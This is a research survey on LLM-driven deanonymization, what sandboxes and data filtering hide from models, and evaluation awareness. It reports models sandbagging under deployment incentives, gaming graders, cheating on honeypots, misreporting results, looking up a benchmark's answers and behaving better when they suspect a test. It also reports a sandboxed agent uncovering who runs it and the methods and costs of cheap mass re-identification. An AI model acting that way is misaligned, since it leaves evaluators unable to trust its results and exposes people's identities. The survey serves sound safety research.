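To get around this problem, Wen and Li created fictional interviews with real people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit's question-and-answer forum r/IAmA and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. A model then used these facts to write an interview with each person in the style of Anthropic's, leaving out names and other direct identifiers. Human judges asked whether an interview was real or synthetic were right only 49% of the time.

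The five best setups, each a model with web search at a particular reasoning level, identified 47% to 48% of the people. Confidence was informative here too, since keeping only the confident answers raised precision in six setups from 18–45% to 89–97%. Averaged over all setups, confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, field and publications together point to one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits.

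These people had all publicized themselves, and every identifying detail in the interviews came from a web page. The 48% therefore applies to people who are easy to find online, and it is consistent with the 3.4% of real transcripts (43 of 1,250) that passed the repeated searches.

The test also measured how much models rely on memory. Without web access, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 had web access, it often searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it. In four-fifths of those cases, it also identified the person without searching, so it was mostly using the web to check a guess it could already make.

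A much larger test on real data found far fewer people. European regulators require Google's parent company, Alphabet, to anonymize search records and share them with competitors. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find named people in those records. They used AI models to compile public profiles of people such as conference speakers, then had a model look for searches each person might have made. Alphabet funded the study and checked the proposed matches against its account data.

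The team proposed matches for 1,972 of 98,501 targets. Alphabet confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle the other 761. Alphabet could check at least part of the linked search history for 1,620 of the proposals, and 5.7% of those were correct. Where a team member reviewed the model's proposals before submitting them, the share that were correct was higher, but still only 11.3%.

This was harder than matching forum accounts. Alphabet had cut the search histories into pieces of at most three records, so the team had no long profiles to compare, and it didn't know whether a given target was in the data at all. Its low success rate is weak evidence about how easily someone with years of posts under one username could be identified. But it is a reason to be cautious about any count of matches that nobody could verify, because it's easy to find a plausible story connecting a person to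 a few records.

### A change in cost

Lermen and colleagues argue that models have mainly made deanonymization cheaper. Pseudonyms used to protect people because few investigators would spend hours on an ordinary user. The agent in the Hacker News study cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Since it identified two-thirds of the users, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. Each of Li's attempts on the interviews cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

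AI agents reduce the expertise these attacks require, as well as the time. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents, giving them only plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The agents had to find a subscriber's record among 1,000, using a few of that person's ratings with some errors added. With eight known ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99% of the time, about the same as the specialists' algorithm. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the algorithm 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%, though Claude's results varied widely between samples.

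GPT-5 outperformed the older method when it had only two ratings to work from, which suggests that cost isn't the whole explanation. On raw text, the classical methods in Lermen and colleagues' tests barely worked, regardless of cost. The cost argument is therefore convincing when models are compared with human investigators, but it understates how much they improve on earlier software.

Ko and colleagues also tested search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with pseudonyms in place of usernames. Journalists identified one woman from her searches at the time. The team selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of them, an agent proposed an identity that the team could support with public records. This one-in-four rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general, because the team selected histories with these repeated searches.

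Models sometimes link anonymized data to a person even when no attacker is involved. In another of Ko and colleagues' experiments, a user asked an agent for an ordinary analysis of two small tables, one of them anonymized, that had one person in common. The user didn't ask who that person was, but Claude 4.5 still linked that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%.

The cost of identifying people varies. In the test on Google's search data, each confirmed match took about three hours of work, or roughly €105, partly because many attempts failed. Even so, d'Entremont and colleagues consider that too little to deter an attacker.

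Low costs matter most when someone wants to identify a whole community. If an investigator needed three hours per account, a forum with 10,000 users would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, which hardly anyone would pay for. At $1 to $4 per profile, the agent would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If it did as well as in the Hacker News study, it would correctly identify about 6,700 users and misidentify about 740 others.

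## What can developers hide from a model by filtering its training data or isolating it?

Developers can keep detailed technical knowledge out of a model fairly well by removing it from the training data. They have much less success hiding simple facts about the model's circumstances, such as the date or the organization running it, because many ordinary details point to those facts.

Isolation usually means a sandbox, which limits what a model can reach and affect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests in sandboxes to keep models away from external systems, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Developers sometimes also expect a sandbox to hide information from the model, such as who is running it. But blocking outside connections still leaves information in the files and settings inside the sandbox.

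### What a sandbox still reveals

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a 2026 experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Researchers put the agent in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they were running it. It identified AISI, an employee's full name, the cloud provider and the hardware, and it reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research.

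The clues were there for other reasons. Domain names in the network settings referred to AISI, a username led the agent to the employee's name, and version numbers and hardware identifiers revealed the provider. The agent inferred the timeline from a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned model names. After each round the researchers tried to remove the clues, but the agent kept recovering the same information.

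Some of this took little inference, since a domain name nearly identifies the organization. The timeline is a better example of inference, because the agent worked it out from names that people had chosen to keep track of their own work. The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment mainly shows how much information the sandbox contained. A model working on another task might not look for it.

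File dates can reveal how someone set up the environment. If every file in a supposedly three-year-old project dates from the same minute, someone probably copied them in together. Some version numbers are also dates. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) mentions OpenClaw version 2026.3.31. A model that finds this version in a sandbox can conclude that the date is probably no earlier than March 31, 2026, even if the clock shows 2024.

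Folder names and instructions often mention things the model doesn't need to know. A folder called "Acme_renewal_final" identifies a client, and an instruction not to mention the merger reveals that there is a merger.

An AI agent can recognize simulated tools if their contents are too tidy. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, creates a fresh sandbox for each task and can connect it to mock e-mail, scheduling and customer-record services. It keeps the reference answers and grading material out of the sandbox while the agent works, which hides them well, but the mock services are harder to disguise. A real inbox contains newsletters and half-finished arguments, whereas a mock one may hold twelve messages, all about the task.

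Removing more detail doesn't necessarily help because, as AISI points out, a model can take an empty environment as a sign that it is in a test. The next section covers this problem.

### Removing technical knowledge from the training data

Training-data filtering removes text about a subject before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied it to biology chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents contained too few of those terms to be flagged, and the strictest filter removed the rest. A less strict version used a trained classifier to put harmless documents back during the final phase of training.

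The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. They also substantially resisted retraining for 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

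It is hard to check that a model lacks a fact, because a model can score well above chance on a multiple-choice test by picking up on how people write exam questions. On the standard test, which has four options per question, always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

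Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because unwanted knowledge can sit in short fragments of otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They therefore filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams but kept its knowledge of biology.

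The effect grew as models increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It may not keep growing in far larger commercial models, because a model that learns more from each example may also learn more from the few passages a filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also adjusted the model between ordinary training steps to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as one trained with filtering alone.

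Filtering training data controls what a model remembers, but the model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A model with web search could find such passages itself.

Filtering also works less well for tendencies, such as toxicity, than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suspect that a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

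### Hiding everything after a certain date

Some researchers train models only on old text, so they have to filter out any text about later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The larger one can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

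Later facts can get into the training data through misdated modern documents and through recent introductions or footnotes in old books. AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert present-day facts. The team also used Claude to rate talkie's answers when training it to hold a conversation, which introduced another modern influence. The smaller version answered in listicles after this training.

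Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close these gaps in a model called TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the words "Digitized by Google". They taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions using only answers built from the words of an old source passage and a short list of function words, because text written by a modern model can carry modern ideas in its phrasing even when it mentions no modern facts.

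They then measured how surprising different models found descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. For models trained on old text, surprise was higher for events after their cutoff, while for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat across the centuries. The cutoffs therefore hid much of the later world despite the leaks. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. The model has some details of that war but apparently doesn't combine them.

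However, a model can sometimes perform a task even when its training data left out the relevant knowledge. After seeing a few programs in Python, a language invented decades after its cutoff, talkie could write very simple ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Duvenaud wrote that Talkie is "basically" unaware of its limit and can't work out its cutoff date, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*.

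Laine, Chughtai and colleagues had already tested this kind of self-knowledge in modern models. Their Situational Awareness Dataset, introduced in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), has more than 13,000 questions about what a model knows of itself and its circumstances. All 16 models in the original test did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

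In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained probes on models' activations that distinguished events before the training cutoff from events after it with about 90% accuracy. They also trained models to change their behavior when they saw headlines from after the cutoff. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the second shows that a model can react to the date without anyone stating it.

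A model could also estimate the current date from how companies usually release models. Suppose its training data ends in January 2025, the company releases it in July, and people use it evenly over the next twelve months. Without other clues, the best estimate is the middle of that period, January 2026. If the model then sees a file from October 2025, it can rule out the first three months and move its estimate to mid-February. The training cutoff is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues note that the stated and effective cutoffs of modern models differ.

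### Inferring a fact that no document states

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave documents that together imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine such hints during training, which the paper calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. The reasoning is inductive because the model generalizes from many examples, and out-of-context because none of them is in the prompt when the model answers.

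In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per city, that gave only the distance or direction between a labeled city and a known one. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the labeled one, so the model couldn't just rely on a close neighbor. The researchers also added noise to the distances so they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorized.

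When asked which city a label stood for, the model was right 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked about food in the unnamed city, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighboring countries. It did both without writing out any reasoning.

Together, the distances are enough to identify the city. One distance places it on a circle around Sydney, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which of the two is right. But no single example identifies Paris, so someone checking the documents one at a time would find nothing to remove.

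The model seems to have drawn the conclusion during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, without letting the model reason in writing, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. They also tried four more abstract tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Flips of coins with unknown biases | Models' answers separated a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4 |
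| Functions | Inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from either of two unnamed functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

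In the coin task, each example revealed almost nothing about the coin. The standard deviation of one flip is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458 for the first coin and √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for the second. Identifying either coin correctly 90% of the time takes *n* flips, where 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)/√*n* is about equal to 0.1, the difference between the coins' probabilities. This gives about 121 flips, close to the paper's figure of 122. The models therefore had to combine more than a hundred examples.

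In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues described the ability as unreliable and thought models were unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety. Their training sets contained little besides the relevant examples, whereas in ordinary training data, the hints would be scattered among much other text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the ability may grow as models improve.

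Later studies extended the finding to other kinds of hidden facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes one in which models fine-tuned to choose the risky option later described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is about models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

These results are compatible with the success of filtering. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris, so the distances only had to identify it, and picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information. Suppose a filter has removed the doses of 1,000 drugs, each with ten plausible values. Recovering them all would take about 3,300 bits, and the remaining text may contain very few of them. Filtering should therefore work best for large bodies of detail, and worst for a single fact that links things the model has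 already learned. None of these studies tested both cases on the same model, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### How much can a model infer from very little data?

An older argument is that a sufficiently capable mind could infer almost anything from a small amount of data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a civilization of geniuses that receives a coded message through flickering stars. The first part is about 4.2 million bits (half a megabyte). From this and later parts, people work out the physics of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the senders. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

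Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what can be inferred from it, but argues that people fall far short of that limit. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 20 bits could at best single out one possibility in a million. A bit uncorrelated with the question provides no information about it.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that a few frames would fit far too many theories. Two falling apples accelerate downward together and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a meter apart, their attraction would move each by only about 1.3 nanometers in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. The essay gives about a tenth of that distance, apparently because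 of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.

The same video could come from an accelerating spaceship, a world where the ground pulls on everything, or a simulation. The essay's own pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made without any relativity in the code. More frames would soon stop helping, because the 21st mostly repeats what the first 20 showed.

The two arguments fit together better than they seem to. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, and a clue that points to the right answer with probability *q*. The clue carries this many bits:

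information = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

A clue that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits, so gathering 20 bits takes at least 690 such clues. Clues that are right 50% of the time carry no information, however many there are. Yudkowsky is right that weak clues add up and that people overlook most of them, but titotal is right that a video of an apple contains almost nothing that distinguishes general relativity from simpler theories. Part of their disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis, while titotal took him to mean that it would get a fairly high probability.

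Unlike the minds in both essays, language models start with an enormous amount of background knowledge. OpenClaw could identify AISI from just a domain name because the underlying model already knew about AISI. Models can be very inefficient with unfamiliar data. Three exact distances are usually enough to identify a city, but GPT-3.5 still failed to name the right one 44% of the time after about 5,000 examples per city. Training may reduce this inefficiency. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune models to infer uncertain hidden facts from sparse observations.

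Models trained on old text allow a partial test of the physics question. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, then on physics, and then on explaining observations that 19th-century theories can't account for, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on its physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But the model was given these observations, while physicists had to design experiments to obtain them. The test therefore doesn't address titotal's main objection, which is that intelligence can't replace those experiments.

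## Can an evaluation be kept secret from the model being evaluated?

Evaluators can rarely hide a purpose-built test from a current frontier model. They do much better when they replay real conversations, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified as real use about as often as it did actual use. But hiding the test may matter less than it seems, because in recent OpenAI experiments, a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test affected its behavior more than being told it was being tested.

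An evaluator might want to withhold three facts from a model: that a task is a test, which test it is, and what it measures. Suppose an evaluator asks an AI agent to fix a bug, and the agent comes across a file marked "do not edit". The agent may realize that no customer is waiting for the fix. It may recognize the task from a published collection. But it may guess that the test measures how well it writes code, when the evaluator wants to see whether it leaves the file alone.

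Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for a real task. Evaluation-objective awareness is its belief, right or wrong, about what the test is meant to measure.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to give a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The answer shows whether the model can tell the difference, but not whether it thinks about this while working on a task.

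Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, usually with the help of another model that flags remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" (alignment means behaving as the developer intends). This catches suspicions that arise during the task, but only if the model writes them down.

To find suspicions that a model doesn't write down, researchers train probes, the simple classifiers described earlier for user attributes, to separate the model's activations during tests from those during ordinary use. Abdelnabi and Salem did this early on in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, then steered models toward or away from test awareness to see how their behavior changed. They point out that a model aware of being tested may look better because it tries harder to pass, or worse because it complies more readily with harmful requests that seem to have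 no real consequences.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared several measures on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors then searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming, which means any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work.

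| Source of the transcripts | Copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

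The measures give very different results. In the tests for cheating, the copy recognized every transcript, but the model had mentioned an alignment test in its original reasoning only 1.2% of the time. The copy had the advantage of seeing the finished transcript and being asked the question. Even so, a model that never mentions a test may well be able to recognize one.

### From rare remarks to routine suspicion

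Spontaneous remarks about testing were rare at first. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls first seeing them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a period when OpenAI was training o3 to solve harder problems, before any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero for tests of ability, so the model had not started calling everything an alignment test.

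Metagaming, the broader habit, increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in one test the reasoning stayed about the same length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that thinking about how a grader works may help a model get high rewards in many settings. If so, ordinary training would keep strengthening the habit without anyone intending it.

By late 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a UK government test, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

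Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. An AI investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal state, and another model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link that awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

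cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't tell readers how to adjust their confidence in Anthropic's safety results. The score counts choices that awareness influenced, without giving the size or direction of the change. A model that double-checks a harmless detail because it suspects a test could count the same as one that decides not to deceive a user.

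If a model writes less about being evaluated, that doesn't prove it has stopped thinking about it, either. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, a model comes under pressure to falsify a log. Between late capability training and release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to act honestly for the right reasons or had just learned to stop writing about the grader.

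### Do probes detect tests or only their formatting?

A probe trained to separate tests from ordinary use can succeed by detecting formatting alone, even if the model has not identified the prompt as a test. Benchmark questions often look different from ordinary messages. For example, they may offer four lettered options or require an answer in a fixed form. Research presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that probes may detect only these formatting differences, which casts doubt on much of the evidence about internal awareness.

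Researchers can check whether a probe detects tests or just their formatting by using test questions written like casual messages and real requests laid out like exam questions. The probe should flag the casual test questions if it detects tests, or the real requests if it detects formatting.

Asking the model whether a transcript is a test has the same weakness. When Williams and colleagues read the reasoning of the copy that classified transcripts, its judgments seemed to depend largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, as one would expect if it relied on format.

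A model that reacts to formatting is still a problem for evaluators. If it takes more care with exam-style questions than with casual ones, a benchmark will overstate how careful it is in ordinary use, whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a related problem called evaluation-deployment mismatch. A model may treat a cybersecurity test as real and still act differently in its actual job because the test didn't reproduce that job's conditions, so hiding the test better would not fix the mismatch.

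As with user models, changing a model's internal state gives better evidence than a probe's accuracy. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a system card passage quoted on Ivanov's LessWrong page. Researchers weakened a direction in the activations that distinguished testing from conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately. Changing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so general disruption of the model probably did not cause these changes.

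This doesn't fully answer the formatting objection, because tests and conversations also differ in style, and the direction may contain some of that difference. But it shows that something connected with testing was making Opus 4.6 behave better. With the direction weakened, the model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 normally did, though less often than Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who saw only its ordinary results would have thought it safer than it was with the direction weakened.

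### How Claude Opus 4.6 identified its benchmark

A model that suspects it is being tested may also be able to identify the test, because there are few candidates. Picking one benchmark out of 100 takes less than 7 bits of information, compared with 33 for picking one person out of everyone alive. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes two cases in which a model identified the benchmark it was being tested on, though no one had suggested that it was in a test.

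BrowseComp has 1,266 problems and measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Its questions are hard to disguise as ordinary requests because they have to be difficult, and an easy way to make a question difficult is to combine unrelated conditions. An invented example is a request to name the novelist who shared a surname with a lighthouse keeper and published a second book in the year a certain bridge closed, which very few people would need to know.

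In two of the 1,266 problems, Opus 4.6 inferred that it might be in an evaluation and began looking for similar ones. It first added terms to its searches that described the style of the question, such as "puzzle question", "trivia question" and "multi-hop question" (one that takes several linked steps). It then added terms that reflected the kind of person who would write it, such as "AI benchmark question" and "LLM evaluation".

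It then worked through the candidates. It rejected GAIA, another benchmark for AI assistants, after comparing its question with 122 of the 165 in GAIA's public validation set and finding no match. This was fairly weak evidence, because if those 122 were a random selection, a question from the set would have had a 26% chance of being among the 43 that the model didn't check. The model then considered other benchmarks it knew, including SimpleQA, FRAMES and WebArena, and identified BrowseComp as the right one. It then obtained and used the answers.

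As with naming an author, the model needed both inference and memory. It inferred from the question's oddness that this might be a test, and it recalled from its training which benchmarks to check.

The effect on the benchmark score was small. Anthropic found 11 problems that the model had solved with answers from benchmark materials. Nine were ordinary leaks, in which the model came across answers published in places such as papers and blog posts. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight. The updated system card lowers the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, and the three lost answers, out of 1,266 problems, account for the whole 0.24-point difference.

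Two cases in 1,266 is a low rate, but it includes only the times the model identified the benchmark and used its answers. The model may have suspected a test much more often and kept searching.

Keeping a test unpublished should prevent a model from naming it, since there is nothing to remember or look up, but the model may still recognize what kind of test it is. METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organization, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. The model that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five tests, apparently for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so its guesses about the source were unreliable even though it had the right subject.

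### What does the model think the test is for?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines what agents do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. It compares six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use at OpenAI.

All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in comparable real situations, so an evaluator who relied on the tests would have judged them less safe than they were. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is watching. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

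With only six models, that pattern could have other causes. For example, the models with the largest gaps might be worse at the particular tasks in the tests. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

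Suppose an agent is cleaning up old files and gets a warning that one folder may still be in use. It may delete the folder if it thinks the evaluator is measuring how much of the job it finishes, but it will probably stop and ask if it thinks the evaluator is measuring caution. Knowing only that this is a test doesn't tell the agent which to do.

Evaluators can't get a neutral result just by keeping the objective secret, because the model will guess at it, and a wrong guess can distort the result as much as a leak. Stating the objective isn't neutral either, because real users don't tell an agent which of its many decisions they care about.

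*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on prompts that test a model's safeguards. The model's reasoning sometimes described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. It complied more often when it described the prompt as an ability test, by 24 to 46 percentage points depending on the experimental condition. This is a correlation, and prompts that look like ability tests may also be less alarming, which could explain some of the difference. Still, it would be a mistake to combine both kinds of remark into a single measure of awareness, as many evaluations do.

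A model's beliefs about its grader can override a user's plain request. In an OpenAI experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model, a version from late in capability-focused training, reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

An objective can also give a model a reason to hide what it can do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a question-and-answer test in which the model learns that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Under this rule, reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, the increase disappeared. The increase evidently depended on the incentive to answer badly.

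### A single line about testing

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut built in to test whether the model takes it. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

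The wording may explain why the two results differ. The line also describes what the benchmark measures, and "agent behaviour" suggests that the evaluator cares how the agent gets its result. That makes the line closer to a statement of a correct objective, which also had a large effect in OpenAI's study. We could test this explanation by comparing the line with one that mentions only a benchmark and another that mentions a benchmark for programming speed. The models and tasks also differed, so Fable 5.2 may simply be more sensitive to any mention of testing.

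The formatting objection is weak here. The task and its layout stayed the same apart from one sentence, so the model must have responded to the content of that sentence.

peralice calls the findings "very tentative" after a couple of days' work. The experiment used one honeypot, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests of other models. Other ways of mentioning a test might have less effect.

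Across a larger set of honeypots in the same experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from TerminalBench 4.0, a programming benchmark, where the weakness was a genuine flaw rather than a trap. It had also misreported numbers in some of its solutions, which at first made the grader's correct verdicts of cheating look like errors. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 still overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that's right, its low cheating rate on honeypots shows mainly that it is good at recognizing them.

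### Making tests more realistic

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing evaluation awareness. Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6 used suppression. Suppression is a useful check, but it requires access to the model's activations, and researchers can't be sure they have found every signal the model uses.

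Making the task plausible may do more to hide an evaluation than adding realistic detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness in open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Giving a fictional company a full staff directory and years of e-mail won't help much if the agent's task is one that no company would assign.

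The same study found that prompts can accidentally make a model aware that it is being tested. Some prompts told the model to reflect on its own thinking, and when the researchers removed those instructions, the awareness disappeared even in capable models. Removing them is an easy fix for tests that contain such instructions.

Evaluators can make tasks more plausible by copying real events. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures staff had observed. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behavior in production. The company changed the model's training and monitoring at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed. The tests also cover only the kinds of failure someone has already noticed.

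Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes a different approach, which is to filter details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods out of the training data. The filtering experiments in the previous section partly support this idea, since they removed detailed technical knowledge fairly well. A model that had never read about BrowseComp could not have put it on a list of candidates.

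But filtering would not make the question look less odd, and a model with web access could still find the benchmark by searching. Cam also says that the case for the proposal rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and wants more experiments before formally recommending it. Filtering is probably more useful against a model that games the details of a known grader than against one that only suspects it is being tested.

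### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations with an older model instead of inventing tasks. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and have the new model write the next reply, a method they call deployment simulation. The new model sees what a real person wrote, including typing errors and half-explained requests that a test author might not think of.

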